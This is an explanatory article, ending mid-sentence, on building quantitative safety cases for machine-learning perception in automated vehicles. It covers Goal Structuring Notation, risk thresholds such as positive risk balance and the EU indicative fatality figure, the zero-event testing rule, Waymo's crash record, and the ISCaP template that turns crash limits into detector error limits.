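# Safety cases for machine-learning components in automated driving: building a hazard rate from low-level evidence and comparing it with a threshold

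## What is a safety case, and what changes when a component is learned from data?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice developed in nuclear power, offshore oil and the process industries, and developers of automated vehicles now follow it too. "Assurance case" is a wider term that also covers arguments about security or reliability. In an automated vehicle, a difficult part of the case concerns components that learned their behaviour from examples, especially those that recognise other road users in sensor data. One way to argue that such a component is safe is to measure how often it errs, work out how often those errors would lead to a crash, and compare the resulting hazard rate with a threshold, the highest rate that the engineers or a regulator will accept.

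In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the computer scientist John Rushby describes how early safety rules told people how to build things, for example by drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. Later guidelines listed what a developer had to establish. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on airliners, has 71 such objectives for the most critical programs, but doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. Rushby explains that a safety case gives developers more freedom to choose their evidence but requires them to explain why that evidence shows the system is safe.

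The word "acceptably" matters in the definition because safety for road vehicles means the absence of unreasonable risk, so some risk remains even when the case succeeds. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, therefore base their argument for automated vehicles on the residual risk. They also distinguish the argument from the case, which consists of the argument and all the test reports and other documents it refers to.

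### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines the notation.

In a GSN diagram for a shuttle bus that drives itself around a town centre, the rectangle at the top of the page might contain this goal, GSN's word for a claim: "The shuttle hits stopped cars no more often than the threshold allows." A rounded box beside it gives the context, which here is the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the automated driving system is meant to work. The shuttle's ODD might be dry streets with a limit of 40 km/h. An arrow runs down from the goal to a parallelogram containing the strategy, "Argue separately over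 driving by day and driving by night." An oval marked with an A, next to the strategy, contains an assumption, "The brakes work as designed." The safety consultancy Adelard defines an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support of its own in the argument.

Two more goals are below the strategy, one for day and one for night. Each has a circle underneath, called a solution, which points to a piece of evidence such as a test report. These two goals are leaf claims, meaning they rest directly on evidence and not on further claims.

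### Where the doubt should go

A step in an argument is deductive if the truth of the lower claims guarantees the truth of the upper one, and inductive if they only make it likely. In the shuttle example, the step from "by day" and "by night" to "always" is deductive only if the two lower claims together cover all times, including dusk.

Splitting a claim over a list is a valid deduction only if the list is complete and the claim carries over from the parts to the whole. The second condition is easier to miss. If one leaf claim allows one collision a year by day and another allows one by night, both can be true of a shuttle that has two collisions a year, so they don't establish that it has at most one.

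In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) advises making every inner step deductive and confining induction to the leaf claims, where somebody has to generalise from test results anyway. He gives two reasons. The first is that nobody can hold a whole assurance case in their head, so reviewers must be able to check it one step at a time. An inductive step leaves a gap in the reasoning. If the gap is negligible, the author could have called the step deductive. Otherwise, something elsewhere in the case has to make up for the gap, and the reviewer can't judge the step alone.

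The second reason is that nobody can measure the gap in an inductive step. Adding some extra premise would make any sensible inductive step deductive. If the authors know anything about that premise, it would be irresponsible to leave it out, but if they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how much doubt it brings.

This is convincing for gaps that nobody has thought of. But engineers often know a little about a gap. They might know, for instance, that dusk makes up a twentieth of the shuttle's hours. Rushby would write that knowledge into the argument as a premise. A numerical case can do the same for crashes outside its list of hazards by giving them their own limit. Evidence for that limit may be very hard to find, but a reviewer can at least see that the limit is there.

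At the leaves of the argument, reviewers weigh the evidence for each claim, and if it is strong enough they accept the claim as settled and use it as a premise. Good evidence is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Rushby illustrates this with a probability model of software testing, using invented inputs, in which an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time. Much of the trouble comes from the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output was right. When the model also requires high confidence that the specification is testable, the figure drops to 13%. Human-made labels serve as the oracle when a perception component is tested, so the same concern applies to them.

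Rushby acknowledges that strictly deductive steps may be very difficult to write, but argues that assurance really is hard and that inductive steps only seem easy. He speculates that arguments for correct software will fit the scheme more readily than arguments for a safe system, which is what a vehicle case is. The scheme confines uncertainty to the lowest-level steps but does not remove any of it, so the argument as a whole remains inductive.

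### What a perception component does

A perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. An object detector, for example, takes one camera image, or one cloud of points from a lidar (a laser scanner), and returns a set of boxes, each labelled as something like "car" or "pedestrian". A frame is one input together with its output. At ten frames per second, a vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers about 1.1 metres between frames.

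*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, puts this in mathematical form. It introduces the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template that ties limits on crashes to limits on a detector's errors. It treats the task as a function T that gives the true answer T(x) for every input x, and the component as a function C that should approximate T. A misperception is any frame x in which C(x) differs from T(x).

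That strict definition covers a missed car (a false negative), a reported car that isn't there (a false positive) and a box in the wrong place. Read literally, it includes a box that is off by a centimetre. Most misperceptions are harmless. Missing a distant car in one frame may not affect how the vehicle drives, but missing a near one for a second or more may cause a crash. A safety case has to count the dangerous misperceptions, and a detector's ordinary accuracy score does not separate them from the harmless ones.

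T cannot be written as a rule, because nobody can list the point clouds that contain a car or state in code what they have in common. This is why developers use machine learning here. They collect examples, have people label them with the right answer, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The labels serve as a specification for the collected examples. For every other input, developers have to rely on testing and the hope that the network generalises.

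More labelling helps, but it does not close the gap. Loba and colleagues call public traffic an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex and unpredictable and is still changing. Incomplete knowledge leads to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this point more broadly in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Classical safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power relied on precise specifications and well-understood components, whereas nobody engineers an AI system line by line to a full description of its behaviour. Their main concern is generative AI, where developers discover what a model can do only after training it. A car detector's task, by contrast, is fixed in advance, and a person can usually tell whether a frame contains a car, but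 the detector is also built without a full specification of its behaviour.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The paper's example is a requirement that the system detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m along the direction of travel. These numbers are illustrative, not BMW's real ones. No current perception system can meet such a requirement with probability 1. Intensive testing will always turn up violations, and although engineers can make them rarer, they can never be sure that the requirement will hold under some new combination of environmental factors.

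So no real detector meets the requirement as an engineer would naturally write it. A usable version must set a number, such as the share of pedestrian encounters in which the detector may fail, and someone has to explain why that share is small enough.

### What the standards cover

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bear on the question.

ISO 26262, the series on functional safety, deals with hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, such as when a chip fails or a program contains a bug. It takes the description of what the car should do as given. Werling and colleagues point out that if the developers never wrote down that the car should slow for potholes, hitting one at speed is not a malfunction, and the standard gives nobody a reason to examine it. The standard's remedy for an error is to fix it, which suits a bug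 far better than a detector that will always miss something.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because either the intended behaviour was badly specified or a component does not perform well enough. For example, it applies when a working camera and a bug-free network together miss a pedestrian in fog. It does not cover the faults that ISO 26262 addresses.

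ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the risk that errors in AI components, chiefly those that use machine learning, make a vehicle behave unsafely. It is a publicly available specification, a lighter kind of document than a full standard.

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO's AI specification are all under revision. As of December 2026, the latest published edition of ISO 26262 is still the one from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on the draft overview volume of the next edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, opened on 14 October. Like the 2018 edition, the draft leaves nominal performance out of scope. ISO began studying a working draft of the new ISO 21448 in July 2026. It marked the AI specification for revision in February, and in October it registered the first two parts of a full standard under the number 8800: *Road Vehicles — AI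 Safety — Part 1*, which covers vocabulary, and *Part 2*, which covers general requirements.

BMW complains that none of the published documents shows how to derive a requirement on one component from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. This hardly matters for simpler driver assistance. Developers can limit how hard a lane-keeping system steers, the driver corrects most of the remaining errors, and developers can check the remaining failure rate on the road. From Level 3 upwards, the driver may stop watching, so safety depends on the components. ISO 21448 suggests that developers break the vehicle-level criterion down into component performance, but Werling and colleagues write that it "stays vague on how to accomplish that". ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this breakdown already exists.

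BMW is not a neutral critic, because it has its own framework to offer. But Salay and colleagues found the same gap four years earlier in published safety cases. One template for autonomous systems had a top claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and, far below it, a claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nothing between the two claims showed how the detection rate affects the crash rate. The standards that BMW criticised are still in force, and the stated scope of the new Part 2 is general requirements that do not depend on the application. A planned technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, sounds closer to what is missing, but work on it began only in June 2026.

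### Reading the argument down and up

If every inner step is deductive and every claim has the form "the probability of X is at most Y", the steps become arithmetic, and an engineer can work through them in either direction. Salay and colleagues distinguish between using them in each direction.

In the shuttle example, with dusk now counted as night, suppose the threshold is 10 collisions with stopped cars per 100 million kilometres of day and night driving combined (all numbers here are invented). The safety team can use the argument top-down to divide this target. It might allow 4 of the 10 collisions for daytime driving and 6 for night, then derive from each share how often the detector may miss a car, which gives the developers a requirement before they have a detector to test.

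The same argument can be used bottom-up, to combine measured limits into a limit on the overall rate. Suppose that tests of the finished detector support at most 3 collisions by day and at most 9 by night. The total is 12, which is 2 over the threshold, and night-time detection clearly needs the work. The total is meant to be an upper limit on the true rate, not a best guess, but this holds only if each lower-level limit really is an upper limit and nothing is missing from the list.

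The two uses complement each other, because allocating a target does not show that any detector can meet it. BMW's framework combines top-down systems engineering to design the system with bottom-up statistical models of measured performance to estimate the remaining risk.

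## Where does the threshold come from, and can it be checked by driving alone?

The shuttle's threshold of 10 collisions per 100 million kilometres was made up. A real safety team has to defend its threshold to an approval authority, and perhaps to a court after a bad crash. The accepted methods for setting a threshold give different results, and one of them doesn't produce a number.

### Comparing with human drivers

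Positive risk balance requires that switching on the automated system lowers the risk, on average, compared with a person driving. BMW uses this criterion, and Werling and colleagues write it as an inequality:

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the average number of harmful events per hour of driving, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. With k = 2, the system must cause harm less than half as often as people do. The inequality must hold separately for injuries of any kind, severe or fatal injuries, and deaths, so a large drop in minor injuries can't make up for a rise in deaths.

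Werling and colleagues suppose that accident statistics show 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving in motorway traffic jams. The human rate for severe injuries or worse is then (140 + 10) / 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one every 6.7 million hours. The rate for deaths alone is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The result depends on which crashes count. BMW leaves out collisions that other road users cause and that the system cannot prevent. The human rate must exclude the same kind of collision, or the comparison will favour the machine. If developers restrict the ODD to easier roads, the threshold becomes stricter, because people also crash less on those roads.

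### Thresholds that don't start from driving

Minimum endogenous mortality bases the threshold on the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. It allows a single technical system to add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 10⁻⁵ per year. Werling and colleagues divide this by 400 hours of use a year and get 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

The mortality criterion's limit is two and a half times the death rate in the traffic-jam example, so a car could meet it and still kill more people than the drivers it replaces. The limit also depends on annual use and would be ten times stricter at 4,000 hours a year, whereas a limit based on human drivers would stay the same.

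ISO 26262 has an implicit threshold of roughly this size, which Werling and colleagues reconstruct from the standard's tables as about 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware in the most demanding safety class. This threshold applies to each hazard separately, however many there are, whereas positive risk balance limits the total across all hazards, which is what matters to road users.

Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, developers keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. The principle sets no numerical limit, and the standard it requires rises as technology improves. On its own it is too weak, because a detector can be as good as anyone could reasonably make it and still be too poor for automated driving. A fixed limit, however, gives the team no reason to keep improving the system once it meets that limit.

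There is a good case for using both, as separate claims near the top of the argument. The first is that the harm rate is below a fixed limit, with a stated level of confidence. Measured error rates support this claim. The second, ALARP, is that the team has taken every safety measure whose cost was in proportion to its benefit. Supporting it requires a record of the team's choices in collecting data, training, testing and monitoring. ALARP is especially useful for learned components, because methods change quickly and any fixed list of good practice soon goes out of date. Which claim determines how much work the team has to do will depend on the project. Only the first can use a computed hazard rate, and what is reasonably practicable under the second remains a matter of judgement.

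Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a more detailed form of fixed limit. They work at the Swedish research institute RISE and at vehicle companies including Volvo. Their norm sorts consequences into classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and gives each class its own maximum frequency. Engineers then define types of incident and work out how much each type contributes to each class. For every class j, the contributions must add up to less than the limit:

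f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < f(acceptable, j)

where f(j,k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j. One of their examples is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h, where 70% of cases cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. If such collisions happened 20 times in a billion hours, they would use up 14 of the light injuries allowed in that time and 6 of the moderate ones. The norm can also include near misses, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at speed.

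The incident types cover every conceivable incident by definition, so nobody has to list all the traffic situations in advance. The hard work comes later, when engineers have to show that their design keeps each type below its limit. Warg and colleagues explain how to write down these limits, or thresholds, but leave someone else to choose them.

### What law and standards say in numbers

The closest Europe has to a legal threshold is an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, given in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation governs the approval of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, but not systems like BMW's. The criterion is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses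 no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which in effect requires a positive risk balance without a safety factor.

The indicative figure is four times the mortality limit above and ten times the death rate in BMW's example. The choice of comparison can therefore change the threshold by a factor of ten, although the BMW comparison is loose because its counts are illustrative and a motorway traffic jam is not typical of European roads.

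Guidance from the European Commission's research centre leaves the choice of criterion to the manufacturer. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the 10⁻⁷ is only an example. The manufacturer picks the comparable transport service, estimates its current risk, decides whether to count per hour, kilometre or trip, and justifies the resulting criterion. It does not have to use existing transport data if none are truly comparable.

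The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for cars that park themselves. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the footnote.

The United Nations rules are newer and contain no equivalent figure. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new regulation as number 185. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft of a companion text as emphasizing the safety case instead of a single performance metric. The adopted rules require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts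 global safety framework for automated driving systems*, but someone still has to translate that standard into a rate.

ISO 21448 distinguishes an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk that the developer will accept, from a validation target, which is what a test must show to demonstrate that the system meets the criterion. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), developers can base the criterion on positive risk balance, minimum endogenous mortality, ALARP or the rule that a new system be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. They then break it down into targets for classes of scenario, which they can test in simulation, on a track or on the road. For example, a criterion might be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, and a target might be a certain number of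 hours without a severe injury.

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK transport department on low-speed automated vehicles, similarly recommends judging each system and deployment separately instead of setting a universal numerical threshold.

This flexibility is sensible while the technology is changing and nobody has agreed on a method. But it lets developers choose the threshold they have to meet, so a reviewer should examine that threshold as closely as the underlying error rates.

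### Which human drivers, and who gets hurt?

"Safer than a human" is ambiguous. The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a system could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. HORIBA MIRA would accept a comparison with either the average driver or a "competent and careful" one.

The careful driver, which the UN rules require as the comparison, is the more appealing standard, but it has the poorest data and is hard to turn into a crash rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its system's collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict. It does not use that driver as a baseline for its road statistics, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Police records may show how many crashes involved alcohol, but calculating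 a rate also requires the number of miles driven by sober people.

Even a threshold based on the average human driver depends on the city. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 vehicles involved in crashes with a reported injury per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. A threshold based on San Francisco would be more than three times as high as one based on Phoenix, and a national average would suit neither city.

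Comparisons with human drivers also depend on how crashes are counted. Waymo uses an estimate that 32% of injury crashes in the United States go unreported to the police, and it raises its human benchmark for injuries to account for them. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator that compares its own rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure will make its fleet look much worse than it is.

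An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. The EU definition concerns the overall risk to occupants and everyone else, so a lower risk to passengers could hide a higher risk to pedestrians. Warg and colleagues imagine a system that causes far fewer deaths than human drivers, but whose victims are all children, because its designers found collisions with children harder to prevent. Hardly anyone would accept such a system.

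Separate limits for each group would address this, and the risk norm can accommodate them. They are ethically attractive, but each subdivision produces a smaller rate, which is harder to demonstrate.

### The zero-event rule

Suppose a company wants to show by driving alone that its vehicle meets the threshold. If harmful events happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number of events in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is e^(−λT).

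The company has driven for T hours without an event. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold, it needs T to be so long that a vehicle exactly at the threshold would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For BMW's illustrative human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, T is 20 million hours. A safety factor of 2 would halve the threshold and so double T to 40 million hours.

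| Threshold | Harm | Rate per hour | Event-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW's example | Severe or fatal injury | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 million |
| EU indicative figure | Death | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Death | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| BMW's example | Death | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

A thousand test cars driving day and night would take more than two years to drive 20 million hours. The EU allows at most 1,500 registrations a year for most types of driverless vehicle. If 1,500 such vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would take five and a half years to drive the 30 million hours needed for the indicative figure. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap".

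A system whose rate is below the threshold can also fail the test. At half the threshold rate, it would be expected to have 1.5 events in 20 million hours, so it would have only a 22% chance of having none. Even at a tenth of the threshold rate, it would fail about a quarter of the time. A system that has a single event can still pass eventually, but the requirement rises from 20 million hours to about 32 million.

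Setting separate limits for groups of victims increases the driving needed. If one group accounts for a twentieth of the severe injuries and its limit is a twentieth of the threshold, showing that the system meets that limit takes 400 million hours of driving.

Some calculations require fewer encounters. Werling and colleagues say that showing a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter takes about 2 million encounters without a failure, which is 1 divided by the probability. That number gives a best estimate equal to the target, but 95% confidence that the true probability is lower would take about 6 million encounters, or 3 divided by the probability. Either convention can be reasonable, but a reader comparing two safety cases has to know which one each uses.

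The formula also assumes that the system stays the same throughout and that the test driving resembles the driving the vehicle will do later, so twenty million hours in dry weather provide little evidence about how safely it drives in snow.

### What Waymo's record can settle

Commercial fleets have now driven far enough to test some of these claims directly. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same places and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

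Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 fewer crashes over all the miles driven. There were also 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

A fleet can establish the first of these results in far fewer than hundreds of millions of miles. At a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the zero-event rule requires only about 0.8 million miles without one. Waymo has had many injury crashes, but it has driven far enough to estimate their rate precisely and compare it with the benchmark.

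The result also holds without the correction for unreported crashes, which is the weakest part of the benchmark. The human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

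Waymo has a stake in these results, although it publishes the underlying data and has put its method through peer review. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. They examined 736 crashes from several companies and judged only 22% serious enough for a police report. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. This was 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers, as Benzinga reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although in Austin the rate was higher than the human one. The study stops at the end of 2024 and includes crashes without injuries, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's later finding of 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

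It is fair to treat as settled that Waymo's fleet has had a far lower rate of injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where it operates. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, although it rests on few events. The published figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the 95% upper limit on a count of 3, just under 8, is far below 58. Some cases may be missing from the count because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time, but it would take dozens of missing cases to close the gap.

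Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it has no separate result for deaths. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and at that rate the zero-event rule requires 300 million miles without one, which is more than the whole fleet has driven. The figures also don't measure safety on freeways, which the benchmark excludes, or in snow, which is rare in all five places. Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

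BMW could not use this evidence for a traffic-jam system on German motorways, because the sensors, software and roads are all different. The same objection applies, less strongly, to Waymo's next software release. The 271 million miles were driven over several years by many versions of the software. When engineers retrain a detector, the new version has driven no miles, and someone has to argue that the old record still applies to it. If a release doubled the injury rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the rate would still be below the human benchmark, and the first million miles would probably include only one or two injury crashes, too few on their own to reveal the increase.

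Waymo describes the crash statistics as a check after deployment. It says that it decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using its safety framework and safety case. For that decision, engineers need evidence about events frequent enough to be counted before deployment, such as a detector's errors, which are far more common than crashes.

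## How is a limit on crashes turned into limits on detector errors?

Before engineers can compare a detector's errors with a threshold for crashes, they have to work out how often the errors lead to crashes. Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 does part of this by breaking the accepted rate of harm down into the preconditions for harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses that breakdown to derive an accepted rate for a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as failing to brake, but this still doesn't give the people who train the detector a limit on its errors.

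Before ISCaP, one group started from the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing, and derived a requirement that the detector place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. Salay and colleagues find this compelling as an illustration, but it offers no general method. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) linked component performance to vehicle safety statistically, for one example of automated braking. It is the closest forerunner of ISCaP, but its example is idealised and does not cover conditions, such as bad weather, that make detectors perform worse.

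The ISCaP template belongs between a vehicle-level argument, which supplies a limit on crashes, and a component-level argument, which supplies measured error rates. For a component C, the top claim is:

P(crash caused by a misperception of C) ≤ γ(C)

γ (gamma) stands for a limit here and in every claim below. P is the probability that such a crash happens in a randomly chosen frame of driving. At ten frames per second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per frame.

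The claim holds only if everything else in the vehicle works as designed. If engineers know the camera's failure rate, they can include it in the argument, but they then have to account for it in every claim below this one.

### Splitting crashes by pattern

The top claim covers every crash that a misperception could cause, so nobody can test it directly. ISCaP therefore divides crashes by hazardous misperception pattern. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it.

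One of Salay and colleagues' examples is a vehicle waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. In the scenario half of the pattern, the vehicle is waiting and an approaching car is too close to stop if the vehicle pulls out. The misperception half describes the sequences of detector errors that would lead the vehicle to pull out anyway. The detector might miss the oncoming car for several frames, or misplace it from frame to frame so that it seems slower than it is. A stretch of driving matches the pattern if it fits the scenario and contains one of these error sequences.

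With n patterns, the limits have to satisfy:

γ(unlisted) + γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(n) ≤ γ(C)

γ(unlisted) is the unlisted-hazard bound, which covers crashes that match no pattern. The limit γ(C) works as a risk budget. Suppose the budget is 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour and the safety team allots 4 × 10⁻⁸ of it to the left turn (all numbers for the left turn are invented). If the team later finds that left turns need a larger share, it has to take the difference from another pattern.

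The sum is exact only if no crash matches two patterns. But a vehicle may be turning left across traffic while a pedestrian crosses the side road it is turning into, and then two scenarios, S₁ and S₂, apply at once. Writing M₁ and M₂ for their dangerous misperception sequences, engineers can replace the two overlapping patterns with three separate ones:

- S₁ and S₂ together, with M₁ or M₂
- S₁ without S₂, with M₁
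- S₂ without S₁, with M₂

(The preprint gives M₁ for the last of these, evidently a slip.)

Splitting overlapping scenarios into separate patterns always works, but the number of patterns can grow quickly. Ten scenarios that all overlap would produce 1,023 combinations. Engineers who only need an upper limit can leave the overlaps in, because counting some crashes more than once can make the total too high but never too low. Separate patterns matter more when the team wants to know which hazard accounts for most of the allowed crash rate.

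The unlisted-hazard bound depends on how complete the list of scenarios is, so the evidence for it has to come from the vehicle-level hazard analysis. Salay and colleagues suggest measuring the list against a US catalogue of the situations that precede crashes.

### Three factors and a guarantee

The probability of a crash under pattern i is a product of three probabilities, by the chain rule. Each has its own limit:

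P(crash | scenario i and sequence i) ≤ γ(i, crash)

P(sequence i | scenario i) ≤ γ(i, sequence)

P(scenario i) ≤ γ(i, exposure)

The vertical bar means "given", and "sequence i" means any of the misperception sequences in the pattern. The three limits must fit within the pattern's share of the budget:

γ(i, crash) × γ(i, sequence) × γ(i, exposure) ≤ γ(i)

The crash factor is the probability that a dangerous run of errors ends in a crash. Engineers can estimate it by simulating many left turns, injecting the errors at random and counting the crashes. They can also set it to 1, which assumes that every such run ends in a crash. This assumption never underestimates the crash rate, and it avoids the need to run a simulation study and defend its realism, but it can make an acceptable detector look unacceptable.

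Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The same figure is also needed for the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, so that analysis should already contain the evidence for it. If the vehicle meets four such left turns an hour, exposure is 4 / 36,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. The left turn's share of the budget is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With the crash factor set to 1, the detector may therefore produce a dangerous sequence in at most one left turn in 100 million.

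A fourth claim guarantees that the pattern has left nothing out:

P(crash | scenario i and no sequence i) = 0

Here again, the crash is one caused by a misperception. This claim would be false if the engineers had listed only sequences in which the detector misses the oncoming car, because the vehicle may also pull out when the detector sees the car but places it too far away. Such a crash matches no listed pattern, so strictly it belongs under the unlisted-hazard bound. But the evidence for that bound concerns missing scenarios, and the left turn is on the list, so without the fourth claim nobody would have accounted for the crash.

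Salay and colleagues expect strong evidence for this guarantee to come from established methods of safety analysis. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the ways each part can fail. Salay and colleagues also suggest simulating random left turns and checking that every crash contains one of the listed sequences. This check is useful but isn't enough on its own. By the zero-event rule, showing that crashes without a listed sequence happen in at most one in 100 million turns would take 300 million simulated turns with no such crash, in a simulator that reproduces the detector's errors faithfully. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from reasoning about how the vehicle decides when to go.

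ISCaP treats all crashes as one severe type of event, but a team can make a parallel copy of the argument for each level of severity. For the left turn, the copies would differ in the speed of the oncoming car, and fewer missed frames are enough to cause a crash when that car is moving faster.

### Splitting errors by perception condition

One dangerous sequence in 100 million turns is far too rare to measure by watching left turns. But detectors do worse in some conditions, such as in fog, in crowded scenes, or with cars of an unusual shape or colour. ISCaP uses these perception conditions to split the error-sequence rate into cases, and in some of them errors are frequent enough to study.

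The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every instance of the scenario. A "nominal" condition takes in everything that none of the named conditions covers. The law of total probability then gives:

P(sequence i | scenario i) = the sum over all conditions j of P(sequence i | scenario i and condition j) × P(condition j | scenario i)

The corresponding limits must satisfy:

γ(i,1, sequence) × γ⁺(i,1) + γ(i,2, sequence) × γ⁺(i,2) + … ≤ γ(i, sequence)

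Here γ⁺(i,j) is an upper limit on how often condition j occurs within scenario i. Engineers also need a lower limit γ⁻(i,j), because the nominal condition accounts for the share left over by the others. If rain is rarer than expected, dry weather may be more common, so the upper limit for the nominal condition is 1 minus the sum of the other conditions' lower limits.

Suppose rain is the only named condition and it falls during a tenth of left turns. The detector produces a dangerous sequence in at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ of dry turns and 8 × 10⁻⁸ of wet ones. The total is 0.9 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 8 × 10⁻⁸ = 9.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is just within the limit of 10⁻⁸. More than four fifths of the total comes from wet turns, so developers should look for improvements there. If the weather records show only that rain falls during 8% to 12% of left turns, the upper limits are 0.92 for dry turns and 0.12 for wet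 ones. With these limits and the same detector, the total rises to 1.14 × 10⁻⁸ and the left turn exceeds its share of the budget.

Evidence for how often a condition occurs can come from ordinary sources. Salay and colleagues mention weather bureaus for rain and visibility, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of cars. These figures vary from place to place, so a safety case written for Karlsruhe needs new ones to be used in Bergen.

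Choosing the conditions is harder. Salay and colleagues propose starting from CV-HAZOP, a method in which analysts model how a computer-vision system works and use a list of guide words to find ways of disturbing each stage. They then keep the disturbances that matter for the task, the ODD and the scenario.

### From sequences to single frames

Tests of a detector produce error rates per frame. The linking expression converts these rates into the probability of a dangerous sequence. If a sequence consists of m types of single-frame error, the limits must satisfy:

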